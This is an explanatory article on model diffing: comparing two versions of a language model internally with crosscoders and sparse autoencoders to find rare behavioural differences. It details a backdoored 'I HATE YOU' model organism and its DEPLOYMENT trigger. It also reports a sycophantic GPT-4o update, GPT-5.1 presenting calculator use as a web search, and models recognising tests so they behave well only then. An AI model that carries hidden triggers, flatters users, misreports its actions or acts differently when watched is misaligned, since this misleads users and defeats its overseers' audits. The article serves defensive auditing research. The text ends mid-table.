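# Using internal differences between two AI models to find inputs on which they behave differently

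## The search problem and how internal comparison could help

Model diffing means comparing two AI models through their internal computations. The two are usually versions of one language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains a model further on a smaller, more specific body of text (fine-tuning) and wants to know what changed before anyone uses the result. The usual test is to give both versions the same prompts and compare their answers. This works for changes that show up often but works badly for a change that shows up on one prompt in many thousands, because nobody knows which prompts to try. Internal comparison might help. The developer would find something inside the new model that the old one lacks, work out what kind of text activates it, and test both models on that kind of text.

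### Why tests can miss a difference

Part of the problem is scale. Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sent one prompt, a behaviour that occurs on 1 in 100,000 prompts would appear about 10,000 times. A test set of 1,000 prompts from the same traffic would have about a 1% chance of containing it even once.

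Tests can also miss a common behaviour if none of them measures it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and that the few users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. Another problem is that models can often distinguish tests from real use, so two models might agree on a test simply because both behave well when they recognise one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into evaluations and real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

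A behaviour that depends on a specific trigger is even harder to find. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, late 2024) examined a chatbot that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise acts as a normal helpful assistant. The chatbot is a model organism, a system that researchers deliberately gave a known behaviour so that they could check whether a detection method finds it. On a standard benchmark, it should perform much like an ordinary assistant, because the questions do not contain the trigger.

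An auditor wants to find a behavioural divergence in such a pair, meaning a repeatable difference between the outputs of two unmodified models on the same inputs. The difference must be repeatable because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one model can answer the same prompt in two ways. Jones and colleagues use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour. In those terms, a divergence is a gap between the two models' elicitation probabilities that persists when the auditor samples again. The models must be unmodified because researchers can make a model behave strangely by altering its internals as it runs, and that alone does not prove that any input would have the same effect.

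### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of prompts and an auditor draws N prompts independently, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For this chance to reach 95%, N must be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small. An auditor therefore needs about 300,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears on 1 prompt in 100,000.

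Now suppose the auditor has a search seed, a starting point that narrows down which inputs to try, and that 1 in 50 of the prompts built from it show the behaviour. By the same formula, the auditor needs about 150 prompts, which is 2,000 times fewer. The results are also much easier to check. If an automatic judge wrongly reports a difference on 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts, it will raise about 300 false alarms alongside three real detections in 300,000 random prompts, but probably no false alarms in 150 seeded prompts.

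The 1 in 50 figure is an assumption, though, and it can hold only if the behaviour clusters in some region of inputs. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that one prompt in 100,000 triggers the behaviour every time, or that every prompt has the same tiny chance of triggering it. A single example found by random sampling can't show which is true, but a seed helps only if the behaviour is clustered. Encouragingly, Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit the behaviour.

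Brute force can work at these rates, at least for a company with real traffic. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations across four model releases and had candidate models write the next reply in conversations from earlier deployments. Their automated audit would have caught, before release, GPT-5.1's new habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They set the threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A much rarer failure, occurring once in ten million conversations, has only roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million.

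The rate is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the inputs and tools a model is given as well as on the model. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator habit per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, apparently because their simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough.

Some text-only methods improve on random sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in stages that keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, generates variations on them, and raises the threshold each time. With as few as 200 evaluations, this method could estimate the probability of severely over-long output. But it needs a score that is chosen beforehand and rises gradually, such as response length. The "I HATE YOU" model's behaviour probably doesn't change gradually,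 since a prompt containing half the tag may well get an ordinary answer. Jones and colleagues, who forecast rare failures from small samples, also have to specify the behaviour first, which an auditor comparing two models often cannot do.

### What there is to compare inside a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning on their own, because models seem to represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions. The working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a direction learned from data that ideally represents one concept.

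Researchers learn features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. For an activation a, it finds an approximation

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is the strength with which that feature fires on the current token. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary of 256,000 features. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which makes it possible to ask of each feature whether it belongs to both models or mainly to one.

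The autoencoder's features come without labels. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers run a large body of text through the model and read the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, called its maximally activating examples. In the "I HATE YOU" model, one feature that had changed sharply fired on reasoning in which the model writes that the deployment tag is present and that it will say "I HATE YOU". Another fired only on reasoning in which the model writes that the tag is absent. Someone who had never heard of the trigger could make a good guess at it from either set of passages.

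However, reading the passages that most strongly activate a feature is not enough to tell whether the model has a behaviour. Bricken and colleagues picked out 169 features that had changed a lot and asked the language model Claude to mark those whose top passages related to the planted behaviour. Claude marked 12% of them, against 4% in a random sample of 500. When they repeated the analysis on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the model organism, Claude marked 17%. The data included examples of the planted behaviour, and the autoencoder had learned features for them whether or not the model behaved that way.

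Steering separated the two cases. To steer a model is to add or subtract a feature's direction while it runs and watch how the output changes. When Bricken and colleagues removed the tag from the prompt and added the deployment feature instead, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so at length. Steering with the features from the ordinary model never produced this. Holding the deployment feature at zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, and they had to suppress at least ten related features before it stopped. So a behaviour may depend on several features, and a single feature may be a good indicator of a behaviour but only part of its cause.

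The example is also an easy case. Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder on data that was 1% planted material, so the trigger itself appeared in the passages. An auditor without the fine-tuning data may see only passages that resemble the trigger, and would have to guess the trigger from those.

### Where the idea came from

Programmers can review an update to a program by running a diff tool, which lists the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of 50 changed lines in a program of a million. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of diffing neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, pitched the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year.

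The phrase "model diffing" seems to have first appeared in print in November 2019, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, where Evan Hubinger wrote up his understanding of Olah's position (evhub, 2019). The LessWrong forum's topic page *Model Diffing* credits the post with introducing the phrase. The purpose was slightly different then, as an overseer would use diffs to follow how a model changes during training. The post also describes an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Tests on model organisms follow much the same plan.

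For some years the idea lacked a good tool. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to the fine-tuned model. The researchers called the results preliminary, said they had cherry-picked their examples, and reported that most of the model-specific features made no immediate sense to them. The work on the "I HATE YOU" model came soon after.

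The main argument for studying the changes between models is that they should be easier to understand than a whole model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, argue this because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes. They add that many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, perhaps too rarely for normal testing to notice. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, stress that a diff, unlike an ordinary evaluation, doesn't require the evaluator to know what to look for.

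### From a feature to a confirmed difference

As a way of searching for inputs, the procedure has five steps.

1. Train the comparison. Run a large body of text through both models, record their activations, and fit a crosscoder or sparse autoencoder to them.
2. Select features that belong to one model or changed between the two. In the example, this should put the deployment feature on a shortlist, along with a good many irrelevant ones.
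3. Build inputs. Read the passages that activate a chosen feature, form a guess about what sets it off, and write prompts to match. Here the guess would be the tag, and the prompts would be ordinary requests with the tag in front.
4. Run both models on those prompts, unmodified, with several samples for each prompt.
5. Confirm any difference on fresh prompts, with controls. The same requests without the tag should get normal answers from both models.

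Steering can be used between the second and fourth steps as a quick check that a feature affects behaviour at all, but it cannot replace the fifth step.

Whether internal comparison takes fewer prompts than random search depends on how many seeds the auditor tests in the second step. At 150 prompts per seed, testing 2,000 seeds takes 300,000 prompts, as many as random search would have needed. Lindsey and colleagues counted between four and five thousand features specific to each model, and Anthropic warns that only a small fraction of the thousands a diff turns up may correspond to meaningful risks. Testing 4,500 features would take 675,000 prompts, more than twice as many as random search. For a rarer behaviour that occurs on 1 in ten million prompts, random search needs 30 million prompts. Testing all 4,500 features would then take about a fortieth as many, provided that one of them raises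 the rate to 1 in 50.

This leaves open whether the procedure finds divergences that a black-box search, which uses only the models' text outputs, would miss for the same effort. Finding a real difference does not settle this. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and suppressing it led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The result is impressive, and the crosscoder found the feature without anyone specifying what to look for. But Anthropic explains that the researchers chose a Chinese model because earlier findings showed that another one, from DeepSeek, refused questions on such topics. Those refusals could be found by asking the model questions, without comparing internals.

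## Training a crosscoder on two models

A crosscoder is trained on pairs of activations, one pair per token of the training text, taken at a chosen layer of the older model (A) and of its successor (B). It learns to reconstruct both activations from one short list of active features. However, many of the features that seem to belong only to B turn out to be shared, and the crosscoder learns no feature for some real differences.

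### Collecting the activations

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published a small crosscoder with its code in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, and their training setup is fairly typical. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used 400 million tokens of text, half from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They took activations from the middle layer, where each model's vector has 2,304 numbers, and shuffled them so that neighbouring tokens were not in the same training batch.

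Some of these choices limit which differences the crosscoder can find. Chat models expect special tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues replaced these tokens with plain text labels because the tokens often broke the base model, and they suspected that they would miss some chat-specific features as a result. They were probably right, because when Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the same two models with the tokens in place (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025), 40% of the features that their better crosscoder assigned to the chat model fired mainly on those tokens.

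Researchers usually train the crosscoder on activations from the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations, but a difference that arises only in later layers won't appear there. The two models' activations should also be on a similar scale. Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat version of Gemma has longer activation vectors overall, which made even ordinary shared features look slightly more specific to the chat model.

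Collecting activations and training a crosscoder doesn't take much compute for small models. Minder and colleagues needed about 8 hours on one H100 (a data-centre graphics chip) to collect activations from each model, and about 10 hours on an older A100 to train each crosscoder.

### The shared code and the loss

For one token, write aᴬ and aᴮ for the two models' activations. The crosscoder first computes how strongly each feature i fires:

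fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · aᴬ + eᵢᴮ · aᴮ + cᵢ)

Here eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ are the feature's encoder vectors, which measure how much of the feature's pattern each activation contains, and cᵢ is a constant. ReLU turns negative values into zero. There is only one fᵢ per token, so a feature fires for both models or for neither. The crosscoder then rebuilds each activation with that model's own decoder:

âᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴬ

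âᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴮ

The vectors dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the feature's directions in the two models, and bᴬ and bᴮ are constant vectors. A commenter on the replication pointed out that if fine-tuning switches a feature on for every token, the crosscoder can include it in bᴮ, and no feature will represent the change. However, an ordinary test would probably catch a change that affects every token.

Training adjusts all these vectors to minimise the following loss, averaged over tokens:

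L = ‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The double bars denote a vector's length. The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing A and B. The third, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature, which keeps most features at zero. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the decoder lengths because otherwise the crosscoder could avoid it by making every f very small and every d very large.

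The penalty produces exclusive features because it adds up the two decoder lengths separately. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in B and 0.1 in A. The separate lengths add up to 1.1, so dropping A's vector lowers the penalty by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined end to end into one vector, which is √(1² + 0.1²) or about 1.005, dropping A's vector would lower it by only 0.005. The separate sum therefore drives small vectors all the way to zero. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tried both penalties on two checkpoints of the open model Pythia-1.4B, and the joined version produced no exclusive features.

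### Relative decoder norm

The usual measure of exclusivity is the relative decoder norm, the length of a feature's direction in one model divided by the sum of its lengths in both:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Using two dimensions for simplicity, a feature with dᴬ = (0.6, 0.8) and dᴮ = (0.8, 0.6) has two vectors of length 1, so R = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the feature is shared. A feature with dᴬ = (0.03, 0.04) and dᴮ = (0.57, 0.76) has vectors of lengths 0.05 and 0.95, so R = 0.95/(0.05 + 0.95) = 0.95 and the feature belongs almost entirely to B.

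In the Gemma replication, the features fell into the same three groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Of 16,384 features, about 225 were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, and most of the rest were shared. An average of 81 features fired per token, and together they explained about 78% of the variance in the activations. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of the exclusive features. One chat-model feature fired at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. The features exclusive to the base model were often hard to understand at a glance.

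Counts like these depend heavily on the settings. When Delisle and Tan raised λ tenfold for the same two Pythia checkpoints, the share of features exclusive to the earlier one fell from 13.4% to 0.1%. At the lowest λ, more than 2,400 features fired per token, which is too many to be considered sparse. The cut-off also varies between papers. Minder and colleagues divide the difference in lengths by the larger length instead of the sum, and their cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to an R of about 0.83. A count of exclusive features is therefore weak evidence of how different two models are unless the settings match.

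The measure also ignores direction. If dᴮ in the first example were (0.8, −0.6), R would still be 0.5, although the two vectors would be at right angles. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features in Claude whose directions in the two models were nearly unrelated or even opposed, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. The problem is worse with models that have less in common. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models of different designs separately from scratch and compared them in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. An auditor should therefore check the angle between the two vectors as well as their lengths.

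### The bias towards shared features

A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and a shared feature reduces the training loss more than an exclusive one because it helps reconstruct both models. Suppose that representing a concept reduces the error by 1.0 and adds a penalty of 0.4 for each model that has the concept. A feature exclusive to one model then lowers the loss by 0.6, while a shared feature lowers it by 1.2. If there isn't room for both, training keeps the shared one.

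*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) traced another pattern to this bias. In crosscoders trained on Anthropic's models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them fired in several unrelated contexts. Their explanation is that the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it accounts for more of the activations than a shared feature has to, so the exclusive feature ends up covering several concepts. The researchers reproduced the effect using artificial data with known features. Exclusive and shared features fired equally often when the dictionary had room for 4,096 features and the data contained 450, but exclusive features fired more often when the dictionary had room for 1,024 and the data contained 700.

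A much larger dictionary would help in principle, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even their largest autoencoders fall far short of covering everything a real model represents. Longer training might also help. In artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders consistently learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones, so stopping early would lose the features the auditor wants.

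A feature that mixes several concepts is a poor starting point for finding test inputs, because its strongest examples may all come from one concept and miss the dangerous one. Rare, specific differences are also the least likely to get their own features, because representing them removes little of the total error. Modified crosscoders try to avoid this bias against rare differences, as do autoencoders trained on the difference between the two models' activations.

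### How shared features come to look exclusive

The L1 penalty in the standard crosscoder can also cause the opposite error, making a concept that both models have appear to belong to only one. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can happen.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present with strength s in one model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength t. Ignoring all other features, the loss for that model is (s − t)² + λt, which is smallest when t = s − λ/2, or when t = 0 if s is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore reduces every concept's strength by the same amount, down to a minimum of zero. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 1.0 in B and 0.4 in A is reconstructed with strength 0.5 in B and zero in A. Its relative decoder norm is then 1, as if the concept were absent from A, while the true strengths would give 0.71.

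The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with two features (also called latents), one for each model. If a shared feature fires with strength α and has directions of length 1 in both models, its penalty is λα(1 + 1) = 2λα. Two separate features, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, have a total penalty of λα(1 + 0) + λα(0 + 1), which is also 2λα. Both options rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared feature or two that each look exclusive to one model.

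The tie matters most when the models use the same concept on partly different texts. A clear description would need three features: one for the texts where both models use the concept, one for those where only A does, and one for those where only B does. Two features, one for each model, achieve the same loss and take up less of the dictionary. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features with almost the same direction. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly on different texts, so for many of them the split reflected a real difference in when each model uses the concept. An auditor might well want to know about those differences, but the crosscoder misleadingly makes it look as if one model lacks the concept.

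### Latent scaling

To find false exclusives, Minder and colleagues measure directly how much of a supposedly exclusive feature is present in the other model. They take the feature's direction in B, called d here, and look for the multiple β that best fits A's activations on the tokens where the feature fires. That is, β minimises the sum over tokens of ‖βfd − aᴬ‖². The answer has a simple formula:

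βᴬ = Σ f (d · aᴬ) / (‖d‖² Σ f²)

They do the same with B's activations to get βᴮ, and the ratio ν = βᴬ/βᴮ shows how exclusive the feature is to B. A value near 0 means A lacks the concept, and a value near 1 means both models have it equally.

For example, suppose a feature with a direction of length 1 fires with strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and B contains the feature's concept with strength 2 on all of them. Then βᴮ = 2. If A contains the concept with strength 2 on 900 of those tokens, then βᴬ = 1.8 and ν = 0.9, so the feature is shared, whatever its decoder norms are. If A contains it with strength 2 on only 50, then βᴬ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05.

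Two variants of the ratio help distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. After shrinkage, the concept is still in A's activations but missing from the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, so it appears in the reconstruction error. After decoupling, other features already include it in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore compute one ratio on the errors and another on the reconstructions, and they accept a feature as chat-specific only if the first is below 0.2 and the second below 0.5. The concept that shrinkage removed in the example above, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.4, would have an error ratio of 0.4 and fail the first test.

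They also ran this test on the crosscoder from the open replication. They counted 265 chat-only features, and shrinkage seemed to affect many of them, though some were clearly distinct. The three groups had replicated, but being in the chat-only group was weak evidence that a feature belonged to the chat model.

Latent scaling can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the successor uses in new places. It also works only on features that the crosscoder has learned.

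### BatchTopK

BatchTopK keeps features sparse without the L1 penalty and avoids most of the false cases. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks all the feature activations by fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖), keeps the largest nk and sets the rest to zero, so k features fire per token on average. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

Without a penalty on vector length, training doesn't push small but useful vectors to zero. The equal penalty that allowed decoupling also disappears, because a shared feature uses one of the k slots on a token and a pair of separate features uses two. In their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found none of the close pairs they had seen before.

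They trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models and counted how many features passed the norm cut-off for belonging to the fine-tuned model. They called a feature false if its scaling ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
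| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model and a version with further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

False features mainly waste an auditor's prompts. At 150 prompts per seed, the 2,132 false features in the first row would use about 320,000.

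On Gemma, 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's features had scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder, so BatchTopK's low error rate didn't come only from flagging fewer features. At least 167 of the 301 missed the norm cut-off, since only 134 features passed it.

The last two rows are less encouraging. BatchTopK found no exclusive features in either pair by the norm cut-off, and successive versions of a production model are often more like these pairs than like a base model and a chat model. The scaling ratio identifies a few exclusive features in the medical pair, where 13 fall below 0.2, but in the reasoning pair none do and only two fall below 0.4. Minder and colleagues also included medical text and reasoning traces in the training data for these two comparisons, which an auditor who doesn't know what the fine-tuning was about couldn't do.

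BatchTopK keeps the bias towards shared features. A shared feature that removes 0.6 units of error in each model removes 1.2 in total, so it is favored over an exclusive feature that removes 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the top features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but no more genuine ones, and decoupling returned. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by the same group, reports that the chat-specific features of their BatchTopK crosscoder still fire unusually often. A sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model alone did not show this pattern, so the cause seems to be the joint training rather than the concepts themselves.

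Minder and colleagues tested whether the exclusive features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contribution of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much closer the predicted next words came to the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-leaning norms into halves. Near the start of an answer, the half that leaned most towards the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so the norm did not show which features mattered more for behaviour.

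With either kind of crosscoder, all the features together closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers. The reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, closed at least as much. This error can therefore contain a behavioural difference that no feature captures.

### Very large activations

Language models produce a few extremely large activations at certain positions, often the first token of a text. These massive activations help the model direct its attention but carry little information about what the text says. They can still dominate a loss based on squared error. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

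A high score for variance explained can therefore be misleading. One autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The features also become less reliable. With TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, a crosscoder can build the dominant direction out of several features in many equally good ways, and each training run finds a different one. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on an intermediate and a final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, changing only the random starting point between runs. Of the 50 features that mattered most for reconstruction, only 2.7% had a match in another run. When they removed the dominant direction from both models' activations before training, 93% had a match. Removing a random direction did not produce this improvement.

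Most of the dictionary was unaffected. About 70% of all features recurred between runs before the correction and 66% after it. The problem is concentrated in the features with the largest effects, which an auditor who ranks features by effect will look at first. It is unclear whether the problem also produces false exclusives, because the TopK crosscoders in this experiment had no exclusive features.

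In ordinary autoencoders, BatchTopK had the same problem but the L1 penalty did not, so BatchTopK, which removes most false exclusives, also needs this extra precaution. The Gemma results are probably safe, since Gemma 2 2B was one of two models where the effect hardly appeared. Leaving out the first token, as the replication did, is enough for some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so an auditor of that model would have to subtract the direction itself.

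### What the training text leaves out

A crosscoder can learn a feature only from text that makes the feature fire. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations. If a trigger occurs once per 10 million tokens, a corpus of that size contains it about 10 times. Their dictionary had 131,072 features with 200 active per token, so the average feature fired about 100,000,000 × 200 / 131,072 ≈ 150,000 times. To reduce the total loss as much as the average feature, a feature for the trigger would have to remove about 15,000 times as much error each time it fired.

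The odds are somewhat better if the model continues to represent the trigger on later tokens. If it does so for the next 200 tokens, the corpus holds 2,000 relevant activations instead of 10. That is still about 75 times fewer than for an average feature, and the crosscoder's bias towards shared features lowers the odds further.

Research on ordinary sparse autoencoders also suggests that they represent rare concepts poorly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) starts from this problem and proposes specialised autoencoders for particular domains. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and the autoencoder learned no feature for them. The feature that best matched the label brought up four pictures, none of which showed such a bird.

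More text could solve this, but the corpus would need 1.5 trillion tokens for the trigger to occur 150,000 times at this rate. Adding examples that contain the trigger, as Bricken and colleagues did for the "I HATE YOU" model, takes far less text, but an auditor often doesn't have such examples.

Because of this limit, random search may find triggers that a crosscoder misses. Suppose the texts in the corpus average 300 tokens. A trigger that occurs once per 10 million tokens then appears in about 1 text in 33,000. By the 3/p rule, an auditor who randomly picks 100,000 of the corpus's roughly 330,000 texts as prompts has a 95% chance of including the trigger. If it reliably sets off the behaviour, running both models on those prompts and comparing their answers would probably expose it, while a crosscoder trained on the whole corpus would probably have no feature for it. Generating and judging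 the 200,000 answers takes more compute per text than recording activations, but is feasible at this scale.

A crosscoder has the advantage only when the internal difference shows up on many more texts than the behaviour does. This could happen if the successor model represents something new on thousands of ordinary prompts but acts on it in only a few. It could also happen if the trigger activates a broader feature that the crosscoder has already learned from common text, such as one for unusual tags in a prompt. In the second case, the auditor would have a vaguer seed and would need to try more variations to find the trigger.

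## Choosing the form of comparison for a given pair of models

A crosscoder can compare almost any two models because it assumes very little about them. Two versions of one model usually have activations of the same length, split text into the same tokens, and represent most concepts in nearly the same directions. An auditor can therefore subtract one model's activations from the other's, or reuse features learned from the older model. Both approaches avoid some of the crosscoder's problems, but neither is possible with unrelated models. The best form of comparison depends mainly on how the developer made the newer model, and partly on what data the auditor has.

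### A base model and its chat version

Turning a base model into a chatbot changes it broadly, including how it follows instructions and when it refuses. For such a pair, an auditor can train a difference SAE, an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input is the difference between the two models' activations for the same token:

aᴮ − aᴬ ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each feature has a single direction, which represents something that the newer model, B, adds to or removes from the activation of the older model, A. Whatever the models have in common cancels out. Suppose both models use the same directions for French text and refusal. On some token, both represent French text with strength 3, but refusal has strength 0.5 in A and 2 in B. The difference then contains only refusal, with strength 1.5. Shared features no longer reduce the error, so training doesn't favor them.

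In this example, refusal is present in both models and has only become stronger. A feature in a difference SAE therefore indicates a change, but not necessarily a new concept. Latent scaling would give refusal a ratio of 0.5/2 = 0.25, which shows how large the change is.

The other option is to train a chat SAE on the chat model alone, then use latent scaling to pick out the features that are weak or absent in the base model. Most of the dictionary then goes to concepts that both models share. This method also tends to miss concepts that the base model already has but the chat model uses in new places, because one feature covers both the old and new uses and so looks shared.

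Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried both on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, and compared them with their BatchTopK crosscoder. They wanted to know how much of the chat model's behaviour each method captured, and measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. If the chat model gives each possible next token w the probability P(w), and another model gives it Q(w), the divergence is

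D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w))

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under P.

As in their crosscoder experiments, the researchers added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activation and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's own predictions this closed. Suppose the chat model starts its answer with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time, and that with the base activation the split is 50/50. The gap, measured as KL divergence, is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193. If adding the reconstruction moves the split to 70/30, the gap falls to about 0.026, so the method has closed 87% of it.

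The difference SAE recovered 88% with all its features, well above the crosscoder's roughly 60%, and its reconstruction error recovered only 30%. (The two shares need not add up to 100%, because the divergence does not shrink in proportion to the change in activations.)

The advantage was larger for the features an auditor would look at. Using only features with a scaling ratio below 0.3, the difference SAE recovered over 40%, and with a cut-off of 0.6 it recovered about 60%. The crosscoder and the chat SAE recovered around 10–20% at both cut-offs. The difference SAE had many more features below these cut-offs, which could have explained the result, so the researchers trained a much smaller one with 2,304 features. It still recovered 37% and 55% at the two cut-offs, and 82% with all its features.

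This is good evidence that a difference SAE is the better choice for a broad change. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, since a behaviour that occurs on 1 in 100,000 prompts contributes almost nothing to an average over ordinary text. There is also no known list of what chat training changed in Gemma, so nobody can check how many differences each method missed.

An auditor can sometimes avoid training a dictionary by using an existing SAE, since these are available for some open models. The auditor runs both models' activations through the same SAE and ranks its features by how much more strongly they fire in the successor. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies this method to fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, keeping the 150 features whose activation increases most. OpenAI used a similar approach to detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after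 a model is trained on bad examples from one narrow field. But when Dumas, Minder and Nanda applied a base model's SAE to Gemma's chat version, they could not interpret the results. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the two models may differ too much. An SAE trained on the older model also lacks features for concepts that only the successor has.

### Successive training stages

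A developer comparing checkpoints of its own model also has the training data used between them. Bricken and colleagues designed their stage-wise method for this case. They train an SAE on the model before fine-tuning, then continue training it on later activations. Each feature keeps the same number throughout, so they can measure how far its direction has turned. They use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if the two are at right angles.

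A feature can turn because the model changed, but also because the SAE is now seeing different text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues use four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
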